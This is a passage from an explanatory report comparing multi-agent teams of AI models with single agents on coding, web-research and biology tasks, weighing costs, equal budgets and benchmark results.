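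A team designed by people did far better than self-consistency on the SMFR puzzle, which gives a table of share prices and a list of trades and asks which investor could first (or last) have reached a given profit. One agent turns the question into a structured plan. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant prices and dates and a third does the arithmetic. Ordinary code then compares the investors. With GPT‑5, the team scored 96.5%, against 57.0% for self-consistency, and cost only 16% more.

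That is the largest near-equal-budget win in either study, and it comes from an agent that was already above 45%. But Jwalapuram and colleagues designed the puzzle for a team and then tailored the team to it. People decided how to divide the work, and code coordinated the agents. No single agent was tested with the same plan and code, so the test can't separate the benefit of having several agents from that of a good program.

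### Can a team of weak models replace a strong one?

GPT‑4o teams scored far below a single answer from GPT‑5. The best automatic GPT‑4o team scored 64.9% on BrowseComp-Plus, 19.3% on SWE-Bench Lite and 4.4% on HLE-Maths, compared with 83.3%, 43.9% and 29.9% for GPT‑5. One GPT‑4o system spent $2,676 on BrowseComp-Plus to reach 61.9%, while GPT‑5's single answers cost $12.70. The expert-designed team raised GPT‑5's score by almost 40 points but reached only 22.6% with GPT‑4o, because the model kept making retrieval and arithmetic mistakes within its own small part of the work.

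GPT‑4o and GPT‑5 are a full generation apart, and a smaller gap can be easier to close. On GPQA Diamond, the open-weight model GPT‑OSS‑120B scored 70.5% alone and 75.7% in a DyLAN team, compared with 77.1% for a single answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team closed most of the gap at about a twentieth of Gemini's cost.

Teams can also mix weak and strong models, as Kim and colleagues did on BrowseComp-Plus. Among teams with a lead agent, mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using the stronger model throughout, and they did better with the strong model in the subagents than in the lead. Mixing did not lower the scores of peer teams. Two copies of the small GPT‑5 nano with one GPT‑5 scored 51%, while three copies of GPT‑5 scored 50%. The strong member probably made up for the weaker two, so mixing can save money on a strong model but does not remove the need for one.

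### Teams that serve a customer

In all the tests so far, agents receive a task and work on it without further input. Yang and Shi tested customer service, where a customer, played by another model, supplies information bit by bit and may ask for things that company policy forbids. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before the experiment and published every later change, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

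The team had three agents: one that planned and talked to the customer, one that used the company's database and one that advised on policy. It could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation. Across three kinds of customer service and several models, the team did worse than one agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. Over the 12 comparisons in the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 points lower.

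In two of the comparisons, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, where a team should help according to Kim and colleagues' rule, but the team lost by 13 points in the first and 22 in the second. With no token limit, the team still lost the first by 10 points and tied the second, using 5.5 times the single agent's usual number of tokens for the tie.

Yang and Shi report a serious flaw in their team. The planning agent never saw the list of database tools, so it often ordered actions that didn't exist, and the database agent carried out only 25% of its orders exactly as written. In a small trial, showing the planner the list raised this to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the experiment. In one comparison the single agent succeeded in 91% of conversations and the team in 11%, a gap that seems to reflect the flawed design more than the effect of teamwork itself. The study is good evidence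 that a plausible team can do much worse than a single agent, but it is weak evidence about how well-built teams perform.

Yang and Shi also tested a single agent that planned and reviewed each step as the team did, with the same budget. On the telecom task with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this agent scored 36%, the ordinary single agent 34% and the team 12%. The team's loss therefore came either from dividing the planning between agents or from hiding the tools from the planner, not from the extra planning itself.

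### Folding a team into one agent

If a team's value lies in its specialised roles, one agent might be able to play them all. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) turned each role into a "skill", a written procedure that the agent can select when needed. A team with, say, one agent to break a problem down, one to solve it and one to check it became a single model call that performed the three steps in order. On three benchmarks, accuracy changed by −2 to +4 points, while token use fell by 53.7% and running time by 49.5%.

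The test was easy. Li used GPT‑4o-mini, teams of only three or four agents, and a coding benchmark that checked only whether the program's syntax was valid, so both systems scored 100% on it. Still, the test suggests that in small teams working in sequence, separate agents mostly read the same material.

Li also says that a team cannot be merged into one agent this way if its members hold private information, have opposed goals, run on different models or need to sample answers independently. Of these, only independent sampling doesn't require separate agents, since one model can answer several times, as in self-consistency.

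A single agent with many skills has trouble choosing among them. GPT‑4o and GPT‑4o-mini picked the right skill more than 90% of the time from a library of 20, but only about 20% from a library of 200. Similar skill descriptions caused many of the errors. With 20 clearly different skills, the models made no mistakes.

Lead agents face the same difficulty when they choose among subagents. In *MonoScale*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) enlarged a team without telling its lead agent much about the new members. With DeepSeek‑V3.2 as the lead, the team's score on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, fell from 55.8% with five agents to 49.1% with ten. Shao and colleagues then gave a smaller lead model practice tasks with each new agent and let it keep notes on what the agent was good at. This team improved as it grew, and could outscore fixed-size teams with stronger leads. Part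 of the apparent disadvantage of teams therefore comes from lead agents not knowing what their subagents do well, which they can learn.

### For and against equal budgets

Equal budgets are meant to isolate what coordination adds. Tran and Kiela (2026), as summarised by Yang and Shi, give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. An agent that made perfect use of its context would be at least as efficient as any team with the same thinking budget, because subagents can only pass on conclusions from text that the single agent could have read itself. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, the single agent was best or tied at every budget except the smallest. But real models do not use long contexts perfectly, so a team could still win on an equal budget.

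The first difficulty is deciding what to equalise. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. If they had matched total tokens, most of the team's count would have come from rereading its instructions, so they matched tokens written instead. Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens, and others match steps or dollars. The choice of measure can change whether the team beats the single agent.

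The size of the budget matters too, because a team has to use tokens to divide the work before it sees any benefit. Kim and colleagues' attempts averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens, whereas Park and colleagues' agents had to write about 400,000 tokens each before communication gave a net benefit. The two figures count slightly different things, but the gap is so large that Kim and colleagues' study, the larger of the two, may have tested teams only at budgets where teams are weakest.

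Identical prompts can also make a comparison look fairer than it is. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same prompts and did not tune them for teams, which need instructions about when to delegate and what to report. The expert-designed team's jump on the share-price puzzle shows how much design can matter.

The most important objection to comparing them at equal budgets is that people who use teams don't have to keep to the same budget. A company or an attacker will pay ten times as much for an answer worth a thousand times as much. On HLE-Maths, GPT‑5's best automatic team cost about eleven times as much as self-consistency, but still less than $8 a problem. That price hardly matters to someone who wants one valuable answer that the team can find and a single agent can't. To find out how capable a system such a person could build, a tester would have to measure both the team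 and the single agent at the largest budget a user might plausibly spend.

### What holds on current models

The main experiments in these studies used models that are now old or small. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations with models up to GPT‑5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jwalapuram and colleagues used models from GPT‑4o to GPT‑5, and Li used GPT‑4o and GPT‑4o mini. Yang and Shi's experiment is from October 2026, but it used cheaper models from each family, such as GPT‑5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

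The demand for a stronger baseline has the best support, because extra computation alone accounted for more than half of the lead Zou's newer teams had over their strongest member.

The 45% rule does not work, at least as a cut-off. Zou's strongest team member scored 58.7% with matched computation, and the team still gained eight points. GPT‑5's expert-designed team gained far more from a similar starting point, and Yang and Shi's teams did worse than the single agent on both tasks where the rule predicted a gain. The single agent's starting score seems to matter less than how far the work divides into separate parts and how well the team's design fits the work.

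These results don't suggest that a team of weak models can match a model one generation ahead, except perhaps on tasks where a program can check each attempt with little compute. However, the evidence comes mostly from one pair of models and from automatically designed teams that performed poorly even by the standards of the model they were built from.

The size of the losses is the finding most likely to be out of date. On PlanCraft, the teams failed because the lead agent divided work that one agent could have done in three steps. A better lead could do the task itself and lose almost nothing. Anthropic's test with hidden facts also suggests that the losses shrink with better models, since groups running Claude Mythos 5 did far better than groups running other models. Gains like those on the finance questions depend more on the task, and better management should not remove them.

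## How much do teams gain in software engineering?

Software ought to suit teams of agents, since programmers have long divided large programs among themselves. In Kim and colleagues' software tests, teams at best matched a single agent, but most of the tasks were repairs or short jobs that left little work to divide. In 2026 several groups tested teams on building whole programs, which takes longer and involves parts that different agents can write.

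### Fifty web applications

Vals AI ran its comparison on Vibe Code Bench, a benchmark in which an agent builds a complete web application from a written specification. Browser agents then test the application by clicking through it, and the score is the share of tests it passes. OpenAI's GPT‑6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 applications, alone and as a team, at two levels of "effort", a setting that controls how much a model reasons. In a team, a lead agent could run up to five subagents at once. Its instructions were to split the work into independent parts, delegate them, and then combine and verify the results.

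| Model and effort | One agent | Team | Team's gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 min | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 min | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) |
| GPT‑6 Sol, max | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 min | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 min | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 min | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 min | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 min | 93.2%, $122, 174 min | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) |

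Costs are averages per application and times are medians. The team cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as the single agent, depending on the model and effort. Only the first gain was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it remains so after correcting for the four comparisons. Each setup ran only once, so the results for any one application could easily change on a second run, though the averages over 50 applications are more reliable.

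Raising a single Sol agent's effort increased the score by 11.4 points, compared with 7.3 for using a team at medium effort. The higher-effort agent cost 1.6 times as much as the team and took three times as long. A single agent spending $3.07, the team's price, would score roughly 83% if the score rises linearly with cost between Sol's two solo results, or roughly 85% if it rises with the logarithm of cost. The team scored 84.9%, so its one significant gain may come entirely from extra computation.

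Most of the extra cost came from rereading. Each subagent keeps its own copy of the specification and its own working notes, and the model processes that text again at every step. At max effort, Opus's subagents reread a median of 224 million tokens per application, while an Opus agent working alone reread 55 million.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a similarly modest gain. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 88.8% with one agent and 91.9% in its "ultra" setting, which uses four agents by default and used more tokens. A three-point gain can still matter near the top of a benchmark, and this one removed more than a quarter of the failures.

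### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*ProgramBench* (2026) gives an agent a harder task. The agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. It can run the original on any input and compare the output with that of its own program, but it never sees the tests that determine its score. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the interpreter for the PHP programming language.

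Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares a single agent with two kinds of team on this benchmark. The first is a team of five peer agents, one of which also coordinates the others. All five have the same tools, including one that sends messages and one that pauses an agent until a message arrives. Each agent works in its own copy of the code and shares changes through Git, which tracks and merges versions of code.

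The second is a lead agent with "async subagents". The lead can start any number of subagents and keeps working while they run. Each subagent sees only the lead's instructions, but can message the lead and the other subagents. When it finishes, it reports back and waits for more work.

Anthropic scored 166 tasks after leaving out 34 whose original program passed less than 90% of the tests, which suggests that those tests were unreliable. The peer team reached an average score of 0.6 (60% of tests passed) 2.2 times as fast as the single agent. The team with subagents was mostly slower than the peer team and faster than the single agent, but it finished with the highest score. Both teams used more tokens than the single agent. Anthropic calculated the times from token counts and tool use instead of measuring them directly, and it tested a pre-release configuration, so it treats the results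 as a guide to relative performance only.

A score of 0.6 is also well below what one agent can reach. In a separate test on the same 166 tasks, a single Opus 5 agent scored 83% after one session of up to a million tokens. It scored 93% after five sessions, each starting with an empty context and the previous session's code. Five sessions have the same token allowance as a peer team of five, so a user willing to wait can get a large improvement without a team.

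Other researchers found less of a speed advantage. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) ran all 200 tasks with GPT‑5.6 models. Their teams scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long to finish. The two results are compatible, since a team can reach 60% sooner and still finish later. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), teams of two and four Opus 5.5 agents led a single agent on two hard tasks from the first hour to the two-hour limit, with four agents ahead of two. The teams and the single agent had the same time limit, but their token use was not equalised.

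### Does the gain survive equal spending?

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) recorded score, time and cost throughout each run. They used the subagents built into Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and let the lead agent decide whether to delegate. They ran 30 randomly chosen ProgramBench tasks and then 16 hard ones. Each run ended when the agent declared the work complete. On the hard tasks, they also tested a single agent with one extra instruction to try out the original program's whole interface and record the results before writing any code.

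| Model | Random tasks: one agent | Random tasks: team | Team's cost | Hard tasks: gain from a team | Hard tasks: gain from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times | +8.8 points | +6.7 points |
| GPT‑6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times | +6.0 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT‑6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times | +2.8 points | −1.5 points |

On the random tasks, a single agent matched or beat the team at equal cost. The team's gains are also small compared with chance variation, since two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about seven points on average. More than half of GPT‑6.1 Sol's gain on these tasks came from one program, where the single agent scored 13.0% and the team 87.7%.

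With GPT‑5.6 Sol, the extra instruction gave a single agent about three quarters of the team's average gain on hard tasks. It raised the cost by 50%, while using a team raised it by 275%. Without the instruction, the agent stopped too early. When it rebuilt a database tool, for instance, its own tests never connected to a database, so they passed even though the tool failed many of the hidden tests. But the instruction helped mainly on a few tasks, and its median gain was 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the team.

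Lyu and colleagues conclude that the gain on hard tasks shrinks as models improve, because newer single agents check their work for longer, but their own results are mixed. On the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the team's median gain grew from 2.0 points with GPT‑5.6 Sol to 5.6 with GPT‑6 Sol and 8.4 with GPT‑6.1 Sol. In a small replication with Claude Opus 5.5, the team gained 12.6 to 18.6 points on three of the four tasks where it delegated most, at 2.6 to 5.2 times the cost, though each setup ran only once. It is too early to assume that better models will make teams unnecessary on hard software tasks.

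Samway and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the largest gains on easy tasks. One possible reason is that they ran their models at medium effort, where a single agent may leave even easy programs unfinished, while Lyu and colleagues used a much higher setting.

### A case where the team stayed ahead

Lyu and colleagues also ran three hard tasks for much longer, telling the agents to continue each time they stopped. A single agent's progress slowed as its record grew, and it kept making small edits to the same code. They then continued from that code in two ways, either resuming the old session or starting a new one with an empty context every three hours. The new sessions were ahead during the first hour in all six comparisons. In one resumed session, the agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed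 only the same tests.

On delta, a program that displays the differences between two files, the team led clearly at equal cost with both GPT‑5.6 Sol and GPT‑6.1 Sol. Fresh sessions closed most of the gap with GPT‑6.1 Sol, but with GPT‑5.6 Sol neither fresh nor resumed sessions were enough to catch up. The single agent had written all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team had spread its code over 22. Telling a single agent to divide its code the same way closed at most a quarter of the lead the team had after four hours.

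This is the strongest evidence in these coding studies that a team can beat one agent at equal cost, but it comes from one program and one run per setup. On one of the other two tasks, the team's lead was too small to distinguish from chance. On solar, a compiler for Ethereum blockchain programs, GPT‑5.6 Sol's team finished about 20 points behind.

### What to delegate, and to whom

Samway and colleagues tested teams whose lead agent delegated only one of planning, writing code or checking it, and teams whose lead delegated all three. Delegating only planning gave the same score as delegating all three, at half the cost. On ProgramBench, the planning subagents run the original program in parallel and report how it behaves, so each one can give the lead new information. Adding agents for writing or checking stopped helping beyond four.

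Planning subagents can also run on a cheaper model. Sol is the strongest GPT‑5.6 model, Luna is the cheapest, and Terra is in between. A Sol lead with 16 Luna planners scored within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70% less. When the Luna agents wrote the code instead, the team did worse than Sol working alone. A Terra lead with Luna subagents also scored 10.3% below a single Sol agent, so the subagents did not make up for the weaker lead.

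Letting agents message each other while they worked did not help. Scores for Sol and Terra teams did not change measurably, and Luna teams lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most of the messages were status reports to a lead agent that would receive each subagent's results anyway.

The best stage to delegate depends on the task. Delegating the code writing worked best on Commit0-Lite, where agents rebuild Python libraries from a skeleton that already contains most of the plan. That benchmark has only 16 tasks, and current models score close to the maximum on it.

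### Eighty agents and a fantasy game

In a larger experiment from August 2026, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each group had 12 hours, a shared forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic repeated the experiment with five Claude models and measured how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) were merged into the main version. It also measured code sharing, roughly how much of the code in the files an agent worked on came from other agents.

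The oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened many pull requests but merged very few. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980. These pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

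All the games were bad. They did not run at a playable speed, and their interfaces were very hard to understand. The newer models merged their code successfully, which is a test of coordination, but still did not produce a good game. Anthropic thinks the models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction. No single agent worked on the same game for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether a group did better than one agent would have.

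### Compilers, browsers and migrations

Several developers have used teams to build very large programs. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) how 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. For one of those families, it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for part of the kernel's start-up code. The programs it produced ran slowly.

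No agent led the others. Each one claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, did the work and merged the result. Carlini wrote no compiler code but spent most of his effort on the tests and tools that showed the agents what to fix. When the agents began breaking old features as they added new ones, he set up an automatic check that ran on every change.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had agents build a web browser from scratch. Hundreds of agents worked at once for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code, and Fortune (2026) reports that no human intervened during the run. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that some agents planned tasks, others carried them out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether the project was complete. Cursor says the agents used trillions of tokens. Even at $0.40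 per million, the lowest rate Lyu and colleagues list for input to GPT‑5.6 Sol, each trillion tokens would cost $400,000.

Cursor also had agents move its own product from one web framework to another. The agents took more than three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automatic checks but still needed careful human review.

These builds show that teams can produce working software on a large scale, but none was compared with a single agent. One agent running the compiler's 2,000 sessions one after another would have cost about the same and taken up to 32 weeks. The compiler might have been worse, or better because there would have been no conflicting changes to merge. The model also mattered a great deal. Opus 4.5, Carlini's previous model, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

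### When splitting the work pays

The compiler project shows that a team's gain depends heavily on whether the work can be divided. At first there were hundreds of failing tests, and each agent could pick a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel and the new compiler compile only a random selection of files. If the kernel failed, the fault was in those files, and each agent could work on a different set.

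Teams are also faster when a task has separable parts. Lyu and colleagues tested GPT‑5.6 Sol as a team and as a single agent on NL2Repo, a benchmark whose tests check each module of a Python library on its own. After five minutes the team had passed 47.2% of the tests and the single agent 16.9%, but their final scores were 70.6% and 67.7%. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none pass until an agent has connected the modules, and the team had no early lead on that benchmark.

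The parts also need a fixed interface, an agreement on how they exchange data and call each other. Lyu and colleagues had a team rebuild the interpreter for the programming language Lua. The lead agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. The team failed 76 tests that a single agent passed, and 69 of those failures involved a connection that no agent had been assigned to build, between the core and two of the libraries. In the Vals AI test, Opus's lead agent usually guarded against this by writing down how the parts would fit together before it delegated anything, which made its teams slower.

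CooperBench (2026), a later report from the project whose paired agents did worse than agents working alone, tested teams with more structure. Each task required adding two features that both worked in the same final code. A single agent succeeded 56% of the time, a pair sharing code through Git 51%, and a team with a lead, a shared task list and a shared notepad 61%. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports researchers' view that models will have to learn cooperation in training, and that better prompts won't be enough. The CooperBench figures suggest that better scaffolding can also help current models.

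How a team is arranged can matter as much as which model it uses. Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode*, compared ten arrangements and found differences of more than 30 points with the same model and task. They made only 100 runs in all, so chance probably explains some of the spread.

Automatic tests are the third condition, because without them an agent can't tell whether its part works or whether a change has broken someone else's. On solar, GPT‑5.6 Sol's lead agent added an error check that rejected a pattern found in every import line. It then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and missed the fault. Two more runs also finished behind the single agent, mostly because some features never worked, so this fault was only one cause of the team's loss.

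However, good tests can't replace a shared understanding of the task. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) looked at pairs of conflicting requirements. A single agent with the scoring tests succeeded on 98% of them. Two agents working in parallel, each with only its own requirement, succeeded on 38%, even with the same tests. Letting the second agent start from the first one's finished code recovered much of the difference and used about as many tokens, but gave up the time saved by working in parallel.

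## How much do teams gain in research?

Research is often easier to divide among agents than software development. Agents can look for different facts separately, and one weak report doesn't ruin the others, whereas one faulty module can break a whole program. Gains in research also matter because some risk thresholds concern AI that can carry out AI research. Developers have compared teams with single agents mostly on web research, where the grader knows the right answers. The largest teams have worked on open questions in biology and mathematics, usually with no single agent for comparison.

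### Ten agents on BrowseComp

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web. The company ran the model as a single agent and in the same two kinds of team it used on ProgramBench, peer teams and a lead agent with subagents. A peer team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 points more than the best single agent. The lead agent with subagents scored 2.8 points more than a single agent with a limit of 10 million tokens.

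The best single agent failed 9.5% of the questions and the team failed 6.4%, so the team removed about a third of the failures.

Each team member had a limit of one million tokens, so a team of ten had the same total allowance as the single agent with 10 million. Anthropic found that cost still rose with the number of agents. One likely reason is that a single agent stops when it finds the answer, while all ten agents in a team may be reading when one of them finds it. The test also did not include ten agents working separately. Separate attempts do well when answers are much easier to check than to find, as they usually are on BrowseComp, so cooperation may account for only part of the gain.

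### Why five agents can be more than five times as fast

The five-agent team was 5.6 times as fast as the single agent with 10 million tokens, and the ten-agent team was 5.9 times as fast. If five agents split the single agent's work evenly and lost nothing to coordination, they would be only five times as fast, so the single agent must have done work that the team avoided.

As on ProgramBench, Anthropic calculates running times from tokens and tool use, and counts the slowest agent's time as the team's. If the slowest of the five agents ran for 1/5.6 of the single agent's time, all five together ran for at most 5/5.6, or 89%, of that time. The team still scored at least as well as the single agent.

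The token limits partly explain this. On a hard question, the single agent could search through 10 million tokens in sequence, while no team member could go beyond one million. The single agent may also have persisted with poor lines of search. Suppose an agent picks a good line half the time and finishes in 10 minutes, and otherwise needs 200 minutes. It averages 105 minutes. Five such agents that stop as soon as one finishes average about 16 minutes, which is 6.6 times as fast. But a single agent that gave up after 10 minutes and started afresh would average only 20 minutes.

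The figure of 5.6 therefore reflects a slow baseline as well as a fast team. A single agent with a lower token limit would have finished sooner, probably with a lower score, and the team's speed advantage would have been smaller. The calculation may also overstate teams' speed. If one agent has to wait for another's findings and the waiting doesn't count as tool use, the team's real time is longer than its slowest member's.

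### A strong lead with cheap subagents

In November 2025, Anthropic tested how much a team depends on the strength of each member. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports the results on an internal benchmark of difficult searches. The lead agent could not search the web, so it had to divide the question among subagents that could, then reconcile their findings. Opus was the largest of the three models tested and Haiku the smallest.

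| Lead agent | Subagents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, working alone | none | 74.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 87.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 92.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 66.5% |

Adding cheap subagents raised Opus's score by 12.2 points, about 70% of the gain from using Opus for the whole team. The choice of lead mattered more than the choice of subagents. With Sonnet subagents, replacing a Sonnet lead with an Opus lead added 18.9 points, while replacing Haiku subagents with Opus ones under an Opus lead added only 5.3. An all-Sonnet team scored below a single Opus agent, so teamwork did not make up for a weaker model in this test.

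Kim and colleagues found the opposite of Anthropic's result on BrowseComp-Plus, where mixed teams did better with the strong model among the subagents. The lead had a different job in each test. Anthropic's lead had to do all the planning, while Kim and colleagues' agents had only about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, which left little room for planning. Samway and colleagues' coding results fit Anthropic's better, since a strong lead with cheap planning subagents nearly matched a team of strong models.

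Anthropic gave no token counts for this test, so the gains may come partly from extra computation. They may also come partly from extra context. On BrowseComp-Plus, the same system card reports that a single Opus 4.5 agent's score rose from 67.6% to 72.9% when it could save notes outside its context and then start a new one. Sonnet gained 6.9 points from the same tools and Haiku 2.2, each in a single run. If the lone Opus agent in the subagent test lacked such tools, some of its 12-point disadvantage came from missing memory that a single agent could have had.

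### The research system of 2025

The best-known claim for teams in research comes from Anthropic, which described in June 2025 how it had built the Research feature of its Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the research, starts three to five subagents in parallel and combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the team beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system* (Willison, 2025). One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

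The 90.2% gain is relative to the single agent's score. It could mean a rise from 40% to 76% or from 10% to 19%, and the team's abilities would be very different in the two cases. Anthropic also wrote that teams use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. A single agent uses about four times as many as a chat, so the team used nearly four times as many as the single agent, though people often repeat the 15-fold figure as if it compared the two.

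Computation probably explains much of the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that a language model graded the answers for factual accuracy, source quality and tool use, and that the number of tokens used accounted for about 80% of the differences in performance in Anthropic's testing. A single agent with the same tokens might not have done as well. Teams use more tokens than single agents, so the 80% may include some of the benefit of dividing the work. In 2025, a single agent also had trouble using that many tokens well, since its context held only 200,000 of them.

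Single agents have since become better at long searches. On BrowseComp, the single Opus 5 agent could summarise its notes and continue through 10 million tokens. The relative gain from using a team fell from 90% with Opus 4 to 23% with Opus 4.5 (for the all-Opus team) and 3% with Opus 5. Relative gains shrink as the single agent's score approaches 100%, so the share of failures that a team removes is a fairer measure. That share also fell, from 69% with Opus 4.5 to 33% with Opus 5. The benchmarks differ, so some of the drop may come from the questions.

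### Planner, actor and rater

Anthropic ran the BrowseComp, subagent and Research tests itself, on its own models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, an independent study, ran five models on 139 questions from GAIA, the benchmark for general assistants, with three attempts at each question. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and compared three scaffolds:

- A single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools.
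- A team of three roles. A planner divides the task, an actor carries out the parts with tools, and a rater reviews progress and can ask for revisions.
- A single model that first writes a plan without tools, then starts again with a fresh prompt containing the plan.

On the easier questions, the team had no clear advantage over the single agent for any model. On the harder ones, it scored 14.0 points higher with Claude Opus 4.7 (95% interval 6.2 to 22.1) and 11.2 points higher with Claude Haiku 4.5 (2.3 to 20.2). The gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT‑5.5 were 5.8 and 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

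A software fault interrupted many of the Claude runs, mainly those using the team or the plan-first scaffold, and these figures count the interrupted runs as failures. Excluding them raises the team's gain to 27.9 points for Opus and 19.3 for Haiku. These higher gains may be too high, because the fault occurred when a request to fetch a web page returned an error, so the excluded runs may include disproportionately many difficult questions.

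The team wrote fewer tokens than the single agent, averaging about 3,100 per attempt across the models against 4,800, and made 8.8 tool calls instead of 22. Extra computation therefore probably doesn't explain the team's advantage, but a difference in tools might. The single agent had a web browser, while the team had a search tool and a text editor, and many GAIA questions depend on finding something online. Starace acknowledges this problem and notes that only the team and the plan-first model can be compared cleanly, since they had identical tools.

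In that comparison, the team had no general advantage. The two scaffolds helped Opus about equally. With Gemini, the plan-first model answered 86.0% of the harder questions correctly, compared with 75.2% for the team, and its cost per correct answer was little more than half the team's. Starace ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off. A model that reasons before it acts already does some of the planning that these scaffolds add, so the gains may be smaller in normal use.

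The study supports the view that a model's test score depends partly on its scaffold. Opus scored 56% in one scaffold and 84% in another on the same questions, once Starace left out the interrupted runs. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but among the Claude models, the strongest gained the most from structure on the harder questions.

### 949 sessions and a strange stretch of DNA

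Anthropic has also used a large team of agents for biology research. In September 2026, it announced that Claude had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial defence system they later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an unusual pattern of repeats in DNA.

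*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how agents running Claude Mythos 5 searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. Anthropic's scientists gave them one research brief, to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. Over 21.5 hours without human input, they worked through about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to human reviewers.

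The search used 215.6 million tokens in 949 agent sessions, an average of about 227,000 per session. The sessions were spread over nearly a day, so the "950 agents" often mentioned in news reports were not all working at the same time. If each session had lasted an hour, for example, about 44 would have been running at any one time.

The discovery came from one session, in which an agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. The team contributed by examining so much of the database that one agent reached this stretch of DNA, on a side path that the brief had not specified. Separate agents could in principle provide the same coverage. The shared task list may have led the agent to the right place, but the search had no control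 group to test this.

The agents' findings are also modest so far. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that cells transcribe the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

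### Was the finding new, and who guided it?

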